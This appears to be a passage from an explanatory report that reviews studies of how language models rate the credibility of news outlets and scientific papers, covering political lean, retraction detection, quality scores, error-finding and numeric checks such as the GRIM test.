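Yang and Menczer (2023) carried out the largest of these tests in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. The revised version covers nine models widely used in 2024: four from OpenAI, three from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and two from Google's Gemini family.

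Yang and Menczer gave each model only a domain name, such as reuters.com, and no access to search. They asked it to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if it had no information about the site. GPT-4o rated Reuters 1.0, and its explanation described Reuters as a well-established organisation known for accurate reporting. Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings with an existing list that combines six sets of human ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

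Within each company's range, the larger models declined to rate sites more often. All the models rated a smaller share of the less popular sites. The Llama models rated more sites than the others, but rating more sites was not clearly better. Yang and Menczer read the answers for 200 random sites and found that smaller models made more obvious mistakes, such as rating a site they had failed to identify. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is aldf.org. A refusal would have been more useful, because the user would have known to look elsewhere.

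The models agreed closely with one another (average rank correlation 0.79) but only moderately with the human ratings (0.50). Both averages cover the 3,077 sites that every model rated. The older GPT-3.5 also had a correlation of 0.50 with the human ratings, so newer and larger models showed no obvious improvement.

Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data, much of which the models probably share. If so, high ratings from nine models may provide little more evidence that a site is credible than a high rating from one. Someone could also mislead all the models at once by filling the web with fake reviews of news sources.

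### What a rank correlation of 0.50 means

A rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the same items, and it is −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. In this invented example, experts and a model rank five outlets from most to least credible.

| Outlet | Experts' rank | Model's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
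| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10. With n outlets and no ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here that gives 1 − 60 ÷ 120 = 0.50. The model ranks the experts' top three outlets above their bottom two, but puts their favourite third. It orders six of the ten pairs the same way as the experts. In a large sample, a correlation of 0.50 typically means agreement on about two-thirds of pairs, compared with half for guessing. A correlation of 0.79 typically means agreement on about four-fifths.

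A rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings, not on how high they are. A model that rated every outlet 0.2 higher than the experts did would still have a perfect correlation of 1, but it might accept many sites that the experts would reject.

### Whether models and people judge differently

In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave six models the text of 2,286 news homepages, not just the outlets' names, and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models included DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. NewsGuard rated just over half of the outlets reliable.

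The models caught between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. But Llama 4 Maverick also rejected 35% of the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini rejected 32%. ChatGPT similarly rejected sound journals too readily in the 2023 test. If one outlet in ten were unreliable, fewer than a quarter of the outlets Llama 4 Maverick rejected would be unreliable.

Reading the homepage improved the models' ratings only modestly. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.86 with the page and 0.78 with only the web address. For GPT-4o mini, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77. Even with the page, the ratings could therefore be based mostly on recall of the outlet's reputation.

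The team then compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 adults in a laboratory in Rome, using 31 Italian news sites. The model and the participants each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. The model identified all the unreliable sites but wrongly rejected many reliable ones. The participants, who were not experts, trusted the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable about as often as those it rated reliable. The model rejected about 80% of the sites that participants trusted.

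Loru and colleagues conclude that models rely on word associations and statistical patterns where people use contextual reasoning, but their study design doesn't establish this. Some of the evidence about the models comes from the keywords they gave to justify their ratings, and a model can give a plausible justification that didn't influence its answer. The experiment also didn't measure how participants reasoned. Nearly all the people and models ranked factual accuracy first, yet the researchers attribute this to deliberation in people and to learned correlations in the model. The other rankings hardly suggest that the participants reasoned better. They gave weight to tone and professional writing, while the model put transparency about ownership in its top three, as a professional fact-checker might.

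The test with web addresses is better evidence, because it shows that a model can rate an outlet without reading it. But many people would also call the BBC reliable from its address alone, and the participants weren't given that test. Researchers could show models, lay readers and professional raters the same page under a trusted name, a distrusted name and an invented one. The change in ratings would show how much each group relied on the name. The existing experiment does show that this model and these people reached different verdicts and stated different priorities.

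### German, American and Bangladeshi outlets

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, also considered the opinions of political camps. They asked three models with downloadable weights to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets, in English and in German, and compared the answers with surveys of the public and with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which they used as the expert ratings. The table gives the rank correlations for the credibility of the American outlets.

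| | Experts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | −0.47 |

The paper marks Llama's −0.24 as statistically significant, but with only 27 outlets, a correlation that large would arise by chance more than one time in five. The evidence is much clearer that all three models were far closer to the experts than to either party's supporters.

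For the German outlets, the correlations with the experts' ratings were between 0.86 and 0.93. The language of the question made little difference, although GPT-OSS was somewhat more accurate on factual reporting when asked in English and more often failed to answer when asked in German.

These correlations are much higher than Yang and Menczer's 0.50. The 47 outlets were prominent enough to appear in national surveys and ranged from very good to very poor, which makes them easier to put in order. The ratings may also have been in the models' training data. GPT-OSS's explanations mention Media Bias/Fact Check 88 times, and a model that had memorised the ratings could match them without assessing the outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check says it designed its political scale mainly for the United States, so agreement on German outlets may partly reflect American categories.

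In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam (2025) repeated the domain-name test with nine models and the country's 20 most popular outlets. They had no established set of ratings to use, so they surveyed 32 people, mostly young and with a background in journalism or media studies. The average correlation was 0.72 between models and 0.45 between models and respondents, close to the American results. With only 20 outlets, though, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a strong one.

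Prama and Islam also report that most of the models favoured outlets aligned with the Awami League, one of the two main parties. This finding is weak because their respondents labelled only one outlet, *Prothom Alo*, as pro-Awami League and the other 19 as independent, so the comparison between parties depends on the models' own labels. Those labels differed from the respondents' for 10% to 80% of the outlets, depending on the model. The study is mainly useful for showing how little there is to check the models' judgements against in a country that the large rating organisations have not covered thoroughly.

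### Giving a model explicit criteria

If a model gives only one overall rating, it is unclear what the rating means. *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) instead asked GPT-4o specific questions about 352 Italian news articles from 34 publishers. The questions came from the criteria of the Global Disinformation Index, another rating organisation, and included whether the headline was accurate and whether the article negatively targeted a person or group. For each article, two of three human annotators answered the same questions, with the names of publishers and authors removed so that reputations wouldn't sway them.

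The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. If they agreed on 85% of articles and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. GPT-4o's kappa with the annotators was 0.71 for negative targeting, on articles where the annotators agreed with each other. It was much lower for bias (0.21) and sensational language (0.17), because GPT-4o marked both more often than the annotators did.

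Kappa rose to 0.48 for bias and 0.55 for sensational language when the team reduced four possible answers to two. Much of that gain probably comes from the coarser scale, since most of the original disagreements were between neighbouring answers such as "biased" and "quite biased".

This method suits a chatbot better than a single score does, because a user can check a specific answer against the article. It also works for an outlet that is new to the model. But it covers only the text. The researchers left out ownership, funding and editorial independence, which an assessor has to look up elsewhere. An article on infusions could also have an accurate headline and a calm tone but make false claims about cancer.

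### Why the ratings seem to lean left

Yang and Menczer classified 2,683 of their sites as left- or right-leaning according to whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. They then subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's, so a positive difference meant the model rated the site higher. With default settings, this difference was significantly higher for left-leaning sites in seven of the nine models, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini.

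Adding one sentence to the prompt could change this. When the added sentence was "You identify as a Republican on the US political spectrum", all nine models favoured right-leaning sites. When "Republican" was replaced with "Democrat", all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones. With "Independent", five models showed no significant lean and four showed a weak liberal one, and their ratings were closer to the experts' than the default ratings were. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics might therefore rate the same newspaper differently for different users.

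Loru and colleagues found a similar lean when models judged homepages. Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, models wrongly classified right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than the rest.

One explanation is that the models are biased, perhaps because their training text contains more criticism of right-leaning outlets than those outlets deserve. Another is that the human ratings are biased. Both studies measured lean as a departure from those ratings, so the ratings could create a false liberal lean only if they were too high for right-leaning outlets or too low for left-leaning ones. If they were already too low for right-leaning outlets, the models' ratings were even lower, and the models' true lean would be larger than the measured one.

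Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models appear left-leaning because they follow the experts, whose ratings are closer to Democrats' views. This could explain why the models' ratings are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', but not why they differ from the experts' ratings in one direction.

Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets may also differ in how credible they are. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* (July 2026) counts 1,231 right-leaning sources with low credibility and 527 left-leaning ones. The organisation attributes the gap to the larger number of right-leaning sites that users submit, to networks of more than 1,000 sites that imitate local news, and to false claims about science. Its list contains only about 1.3 times as many clearly right-leaning sources as clearly left-leaning ones, so the larger number of right-leaning sources doesn't fully explain a gap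 of 2.3 to 1. But the list grows through users' submissions, so it is not a random sample of either side.

Subtracting the experts' ratings from a model's removes real differences between outlets only if the model and the experts use the scale in the same way. Suppose experts give a left-leaning outlet 0.8 and a right-leaning one 0.4, and a model that tends towards extreme ratings gives them 0.9 and 0.3. The differences are +0.1 and −0.1, which would count as a liberal lean even if the outlets' politics had no effect on the model's ratings. The left-leaning sites in Yang and Menczer's study tended to have higher human ratings, so this could have affected their results. A model that avoided extreme ratings would produce the opposite error. Loru and colleagues' two categories have a related problem, since an outlet with 61 points and one with 100 are both "reliable". If more of the reliable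 right-leaning outlets were near the cut-off, even an unbiased judge would reject more of them.

Some of these explanations are testable:

- Researchers could compare left- and right-leaning outlets with the same NewsGuard score. A lean that disappeared would have come from the scale or the cut-off.
- They could put the same article under a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet's name. Any consistent difference in the ratings would come from the model.
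- Fact-checkers could examine randomly chosen articles without knowing who published them. Their error counts would show whether the human ratings are unfair to either side.

Yang and Menczer cite an experiment by Pennycook and Rand (2019) in which people's ratings of news sources followed their own politics, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with those of experts. This makes it less likely that the expert ratings used as a benchmark merely express one party's opinion. The 2024 models therefore probably have some liberal lean, though its size is uncertain. The other models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their results may not hold for current models.

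### From ratings to citations

Rating a site when asked is a different task from choosing which sites to cite. To answer a question about vitamin infusions, a search product has to consider how relevant and recent each page is, as well as who published it. Yang and Menczer note that leaked instructions for popular chatbots appear to tell them to prefer credible sources. The developers had not confirmed this, and it is unclear how the models apply such instructions.

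In 2024, Google's AI summaries recommended that people eat rocks, which Google blamed on low-quality sources. In the study of stem cell questions, chatbots directed users to private providers selling treatments. Neither case shows how the systems would have rated those sites if asked.

To compare a model's ratings with its citations, researchers would need to record every page a product retrieved, note which ones it cited, and have the same model rate each site. Suppose a search on infusions returned six clinics and two hospitals, and the answer cited three of the clinics and one hospital. Clinics would make up 75% of both the retrieved and the cited sites. If the model rated hospitals far above clinics when asked, those ratings would have had no visible effect on which sites it cited.

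The choice also depends on what the search returns. A search on an obscure claim may return only unfamiliar sites, and Yang and Menczer warn that a model forced to summarise them could spread low-quality material. They suggest giving the model credibility ratings along with the pages. Some products may already do something like this, since NewsGuard says that leading AI companies and search engines use its data. If a product filters its results by NewsGuard scores, its citations will score well with NewsGuard, so researchers would need a different measure to test whether the model itself can judge sources.

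## Judging the individual paper

Jane is asking about one paper, but a journal's reputation only reflects what the journal usually publishes. The assessor still has to check whether the journal has withdrawn this paper, whether the paper's reasoning contains errors and whether its numbers are possible.

### How much a journal's name tells about its papers

*High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area* (Hall and Hendricks, 2020) estimates how often medical journals report effects that don't exist. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The false discovery rate is the share of significant results for which there is no real effect.

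The method estimates the share of false results from the distribution of p-values, because nobody can see directly which results are false. When there is no effect, all p-values between 0 and 0.05 are equally likely, so about a fifth of them should fall between 0.04 and 0.05. P-values from real effects bunch near zero. Hall and Hendricks collected p-values from over 30,000 abstracts that 94 journals published between 2011 and 2015. For each journal and year, a program found the mixture of the two patterns that best fitted the data, and the share of the no-effect pattern was the estimated false discovery rate.

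The estimated rate was 26.4% for cancer journals and 19.4% for general medical journals. It was about 2 percentage points higher for each halving of a journal's impact factor. The rate was 24.1% for open-access journals and 22.5% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These differences are small for anyone judging one paper. Going from an impact factor of 2 to 32 takes four doublings, which would lower the rate by about 8 points. If the rate fell from 26% to 18%, a reader's confidence in a significant finding should rise from 74% to 82%.

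The rates are less certain than the comparisons. Some researchers try several analyses and report whichever gives a p-value below 0.05, which distorts the pattern. Hall and Hendricks have to assume that any such distortion is similar across journals. They also expect their sample to underrepresent predatory journals, because the index they used tends to exclude them.

Nieminen and Uribe (2021), in *The Quality of Statistical Reporting and Data Presentation in Predatory Dental Journals*, scored 150 dental articles from 0 to 10 on how well they described their statistics and presented their data. The average was 2.5 in predatory journals, 4.8 in legitimate open-access journals and 5.6 in leading subscription journals. But the scores overlapped. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a random paper from a predatory journal would outscore one from a legitimate open-access journal about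 one time in six.

All the legitimate papers were randomised trials and most of the predatory ones were not, so study type may explain part of the gap, although Nieminen and Uribe doubt it. Their checklist covers only reporting, so a paper could score 10 by describing the wrong analysis well.

*Distinguishing articles in questionable and non-questionable journals using quantitative indicators* (Stephen, 2024) compared 1,714 psychology articles from questionable journals with 3,591 from other journals. The questionable group departed from the field's norms on the measures that reviewing and editing tend to affect. But the other journals also published articles with misinterpreted statistics and missing ethics statements. Stephen cites an earlier study of 353 articles in questionable nursing journals, which rated 48.4% poor, 47.9% average and 3.7% excellent, and found that 5% contained information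 that could harm patients. A chatbot that rejected every paper from those journals would have discarded about as many average or excellent papers as poor ones.

### What a model remembers about retractions

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and normally leaves the paper online with a mark such as "RETRACTED:" in front of the title. Databases then have to update their records. According to *Predicting retracted research*, Retraction Watch compiles its database from journals, institutional reports, social media and tips, but the database misses "stealth" retractions that journals never announced.

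If a paper was retracted after a model's training data ended, that data contains no record of the retraction. Copies saved before the retraction, such as preprints or PDFs on a laboratory's website, aren't marked as retracted either, so uploading one doesn't give the model that information.

In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari, Katsirea and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 widely shared studies, 30 times each. All of the studies had been retracted or had other known problems. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the studies got relatively high scores.

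The team also asked ChatGPT whether specific claims from retracted articles were true. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that ChatGPT treated the claims as true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and called them false in 1% of cases. Some of the favorable answers may have been right, because a journal can retract a paper whose conclusion other studies support.

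The first request was about quality, so ChatGPT might have been able to identify retractions that it didn't mention. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three downloadable models without search directly whether 161 high-profile retracted articles had been retracted. Journals had retracted them all before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

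All three systems identified the same 14 articles as retracted, whereas unrelated guesses would have produced less than one such match. They had apparently learned a few famous cases in training. When they wrongly answered no, their answers often gave the reason that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, as if they had checked only the text they were given.

Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly labelled an article as retracted in only 28 of about 48,800 usable answers (0.06%). But retractions are also rare. In Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, puts the current rate at about two papers in 1,000. At these rates, a model that detects 15% of retractions would correctly flag 30 of the 200 retracted papers among 100,000 and wrongly flag about 57 others, so only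 about a third of the flagged papers would be retracted. That share is probably an overestimate, since it assumes that models recognise ordinary retractions as often as famous ones.

A model's false accusation against a paper can look convincing. One model invented a complete retraction notice for a sound article, alleging plagiarism and mathematical errors, and attributed the notice to a journal that had never published the article.

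### Retractions when the tool can search

A tool with search can open the article's page, where a retraction should be marked. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article itself, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

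| Tool | Articles with all five answers right (of 15) | Articles that topic overviews included without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The three tools with no perfect results are the ones that companies sell for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on their own databases, which aren't regularly updated from sources such as PubMed.

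The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. But the test was easy in another way, because the team asked about retraction only for retracted papers. A tool that called every paper retracted would have lost no points on that question.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a better design. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications: 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 publications by other people named J. Boldt. A chatbot therefore couldn't succeed just by distrusting the name. The chatbots were unreliable at identifying the retracted papers and gave different answers to the same prompt.

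Results for a single tool can vary a great deal between tests. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to the AI Incident Database, Elicit used 5 of the papers without a warning, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. Consensus has since added retraction data from several sources. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* tried one retracted paper on mentoring, probably an easier test because the retraction was well publicised. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged this paper, while SciSpace and others summarised it without a warning.

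A tool can also avoid a retracted paper by failing to find it. *AI misuse of retracted literature* used questions based on 93 retracted stem cell articles. ChatGPT 4o based 74 answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind a question, so DeepSeek's low number doesn't show that it recognised the retractions.

These tests all used systems from 2025, but the problem had not disappeared by October 2026. That month, McIntosh and Agrawal described asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on two subjects in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (2026). On soy labels and taste, ChatGPT named a study retracted in 2017. On an immune-system protein, it recommended a 2015 paper retracted in 2024 for falsified data. McIntosh and Agrawal don't report the model version or search setting, and two failures aren't enough to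 estimate an error rate.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes that benchmarks for AI research systems should include a score for handling retractions:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited without context ÷ citations that support a claim)

A system that cited 500 papers and missed one retraction would score 0.998. According to the paper, a system citing broadly could often score this high without checking anything, because so few papers are retracted. The score becomes useful on contested topics, where retracted papers are more common.

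An assessor doesn't need to judge a single paper, because they can look up its DOI on the publisher's site and in Retraction Watch's database. A chatbot with search can do the same if someone tells it to.

### Quality scores from a title and abstract

Most papers are not retracted, but readers still want to know which of them are good. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) compared ChatGPT's quality scores for 107,212 British articles with results from the REF, Britain's national research assessment. GPT-4o's scores correlated positively with the experts' in 33 of 34 fields, and more strongly than long-term citation rates did in 21. Citations were more useful in physics, the clearest exception. GPT-5 mini did better still. When Thelwall compared averages for whole departments, it beat citations in 31 fields, with correlations as high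 as 0.905.

That figure is of little use for judging any one paper. The REF's organisers deleted the grades of individual articles and published only each department's results, so researchers give every article its department's average. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026), in *Can small and reasoning large language models score journal articles*, explain that if 90% of a department's papers earned four stars and 10% earned three, every paper counts as 3.9, regardless of its own grade. Using the average weakens the measured correlation for articles, but it can also credit a model for giving high scores to a strong department's usual topics or writing style. Averaging the model's scores over a department then cancels out many of its mistakes about single papers.

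*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of 58 individual articles from one department with scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scores correlated moderately with the ratings, whether the model had the full text or only the title and abstract. The researchers conclude that the score is "a guess rather than an evaluation". For example, an abstract rarely explains what happened to patients who dropped out of a trial, and a model that can do without this information is not judging the trial's methods.

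Thelwall and Mohammadi found no clear advantage for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. This is further evidence that the scores don't depend on finding flaws, since the extra work should have helped if they did.

The scores may still partly reflect the soundness of a study, since careful researchers often write careful abstracts. But authors can change an abstract without improving the study. Long, complicated abstracts tend to get high ChatGPT scores, so authors could start by making theirs longer and more complicated. They could also download a model and rewrite the abstract until its score rose. Thelwall and Mohammadi's results suggest that a medium-sized model would be enough, since such models scored papers about as well as GPT-4o mini.

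Reputation can affect the scores too. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues put different names and universities on economics papers. The models favoured elite institutions and prominent men, according to a summary that Reinstein and colleagues mark as needing a check.

Researchers could test what the scores measure by introducing errors that invalidate the analysis in a paper's full text, without changing its abstract. If the score stayed the same, the model would be responding to how sound the paper looks.

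### Asking a model to find serious errors

A model can also list specific errors instead of giving a score. In an early test for *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers and planted an error in each. GPT-4 found seven of the errors, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started with 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a large public archive of preprints, because of critical errors. They kept 1,225 whose authors had explained the error clearly, and tested models on 245 of these. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. A report counted only if two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, both accepted it. The table gives the results for papers given to the models as PDFs.

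| Model | Papers in which it found the admitted error | Reported problems that both judges accepted | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2% | 29.5% | $0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 35.2% | $0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 23.3% | $0.03 |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | 26.7% | $0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | 36.4% | $0.16 |

Claude reported no problems in 65% of the PDFs. Its success rate rose to 24.1% when the researchers supplied the papers' source text, so some of its failures may have come from trouble reading the PDFs.

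The percentages depend heavily on which model judges the answers. o3 would have scored 80.4% on finding the admitted errors if Gemini had been the only judge, but 50.2% if o3 had judged itself. Gemini once rated a complaint about an unnumbered equation as "extremely likely" to refer to equation 13, which the author had mentioned. Requiring both models to agree guards against such leniency, but no subject expert determined which model was right.

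The test also favoured errors that are visible on the page. About four-fifths of the papers were in mathematics or physics, where a reader can find a faulty step in a written proof. Zhang and Abernethy removed errors that a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript, such as unreliable raw data or a bug in the code. A model would probably do worse on a clinical paper like Jane's, where the worst problems may be in the patients' records.

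The models date from early 2025, and current ones should do better, especially in mathematics. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that this kind of test uses a prompt written specifically to extract errors and doesn't evaluate complete reviewing systems. Its own benchmark plants errors of known type and severity so researchers can see what a system misses.

False alarms are the harder problem. After his retraction test, Thelwall asked the same three models whether thousands of published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. Gemma 3 found clear errors in at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and GPT-OSS in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. Thelwall checked 30 articles and found that some of the claimed errors were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Two of the claims were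 plausible but too complex for him to be sure.

A warning from Gemma is therefore almost no evidence that a paper is seriously flawed. Even if Gemma flagged every seriously flawed paper and 97% of the others, the likelihood ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. A specific complaint can still be useful if the user checks it against the paper.

Reinstein and colleagues plan to compare GPT-5 Pro with human reviewers at The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research in public. The model will rate 59 papers on the same criteria as the experts, identify each paper's main claims and write reviews. The published reviews may be in the model's training data, so a second stage will use papers whose human reviews are not yet public. The October 2025 plan gives no results. Agreement with the experts would not prove the model's ratings correct, because experts can miss errors too.

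### Checking the printed numbers

Some errors can be found with simple arithmetic. Papers often print a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value. The first two determine the third, so a program can recompute it. Suppose a paper reports t = 1.80 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.04. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.08, which is not significant. A one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, gives about 0.04, so the checker should see whether the authors said they used one. Stephen used misreported p-values as one measure in the psychology comparison because a program can count them in thousands of papers.

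The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised, checks averages. (The name stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means.) Suppose 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 25, which is a multiple of 0.04. The nearest possibilities are:

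86 ÷ 25 = 3.44 and 87 ÷ 25 = 3.48

No set of 25 whole-number answers can have a mean of 3.47. The same reasoning works for percentages. If Jane's article reported that tumours shrank in 37% of 25 patients, something would be wrong, because nine patients are 36% and ten are 40%.

An impossible number doesn't prove fraud. The authors may have mistyped it, or some people may have skipped the question. If six of the 25 skipped it, the other 19 answers could add up to 66, which gives a mean of 3.47. The test also becomes less useful as samples grow. With 100 or more whole-number answers, every mean with two decimal places is possible. The same is true if 25 people each answer four questions and the paper averages all 100 answers.

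A language model can make mistakes when it does this arithmetic on its own, so a system that can run code should use code for it. The system still has to read the paper correctly, because misreading the sample size would make a sound result look impossible.

### What consistent numbers leave open

Someone who made up means at random for groups of 25 would hit a possible value about a quarter of the time. With ten such means, the chance that all of them would pass is about one in a million, so the GRIM test catches this kind of invention very well. But a forger who invents 25 individual answers and lets a spreadsheet calculate the mean will pass every time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 between honest data and this kind of forgery. Recomputing the p-values won't help either, because they will follow correctly from the invented data.

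Paper mills, which sell fake papers, can take enough care to make a paper internally consistent. A model that reads such a paper closely may find no error, because the false part is the claim that the study took place.

The record of retractions doesn't show how common such papers are. Sokolov says the current retraction rate measures cleanup, not how much bad research remains. He collected nearly 15,000 retraction records, mainly from computer science, and found that direct misconduct over authorship accounted for less than 2% of them. Daily Baltic explains that people usually sell authorship in private conversations that leave no clear trace in the paper, and that publishers can usually document only what they can prove.

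Someone may also have bought authorship of a paper that reports real work, so the sale doesn't show whether the finding is true. An investigator would need the hospital's records, or at least the original data, to learn whether Jane's article describes real patients.

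## What can stand in for replication

A chatbot can't replicate the study in Jane's article. Nor can it check the study as a sceptical doctor might, by observing the phenomenon (here, examining patients before and after treatment), inspecting data that the authors didn't share, or asking the authors how they chose their patients. Tools can remove some of these limits.

| Check | With search | With code | With laboratory equipment |
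|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the experiment | Can find a repeat by someone else | Possible if the experiment runs on a computer | Possible for chemicals or cells, but not for patients |
| Observe the phenomenon | Can find published images and measurements | Can analyse those images and measurements | Can measure whatever the instruments reach |
| Inspect unpublished data | Only if someone has since posted them | No change | No change |
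| Question the authors | Can find their replies to earlier critics | No change | No change |

A system with an email account could write to the authors, but they might not reply. A laboratory robot could answer only part of Jane's question, because something that kills cancer cells in a dish may do nothing for a patient. For most questions the system needs a substitute for replication, and some substitutes provide much stronger evidence than others.

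### How much a replication is worth

Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being real, and a program predicts from the paper's text whether it is. The program is right for 70% of real findings and 70% of false ones. A favourable prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.3.

A replication might have 90% power, meaning that it succeeds 90% of the time if the effect exists, and a 5% chance of succeeding by luck if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of a success is then 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18.

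| Evidence | Chance the finding is real, starting from 50% | Starting from 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable prediction | 70% | 24% |
| Successful replication | 95% | 71% |
| Unfavourable prediction | 30% | 6% |
| Failed replication | 10% | 1% |

The second column of results is probably closer to Jane's case. According to Emirates 24/7's *Can AI predict drug trial failures before they happen?*, regulators approve only around 12% of the drug candidates that companies test in people. Approval doesn't always mean a drug works, but 12% is a more sensible starting point than 50% for an unproven cancer treatment.

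The 70% is generous to the program in one respect. Researchers can't train a program on the truth, so they train it on the results of replications, which are sometimes wrong. If the program is right about 70% of replication results, and the replications have the error rates above, the chance of a favourable prediction is:

- for a real finding, 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.66
- for a false finding, 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.32

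The likelihood ratio drops to about 2.1, which raises 50% to 67%.

### Finding a replication that someone else ran

A published replication is nearly as useful to a text-trained system as one the system ran itself, if the system can find the report and has reason to trust the team. One place to look is the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training, whose collection of replications supplied training data for a forecasting competition, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Launched*.

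Many replications are never published. The New York Times (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated an AI study and failed to match its results, but a journal rejected her paper as not novel enough. When a search finds no failed replications, the reason may be that nobody tried to replicate the study or that nobody would publish the attempt.

A system that finds a replication still has to decide whether it succeeded, which can be difficult. The largest recent evidence comes from SCORE, a project funded by the US military's research agency DARPA, in which 865 researchers examined social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that SCORE's replication teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers. They counted a replication as successful if it gave a statistically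 significant result in the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of the papers replicated.

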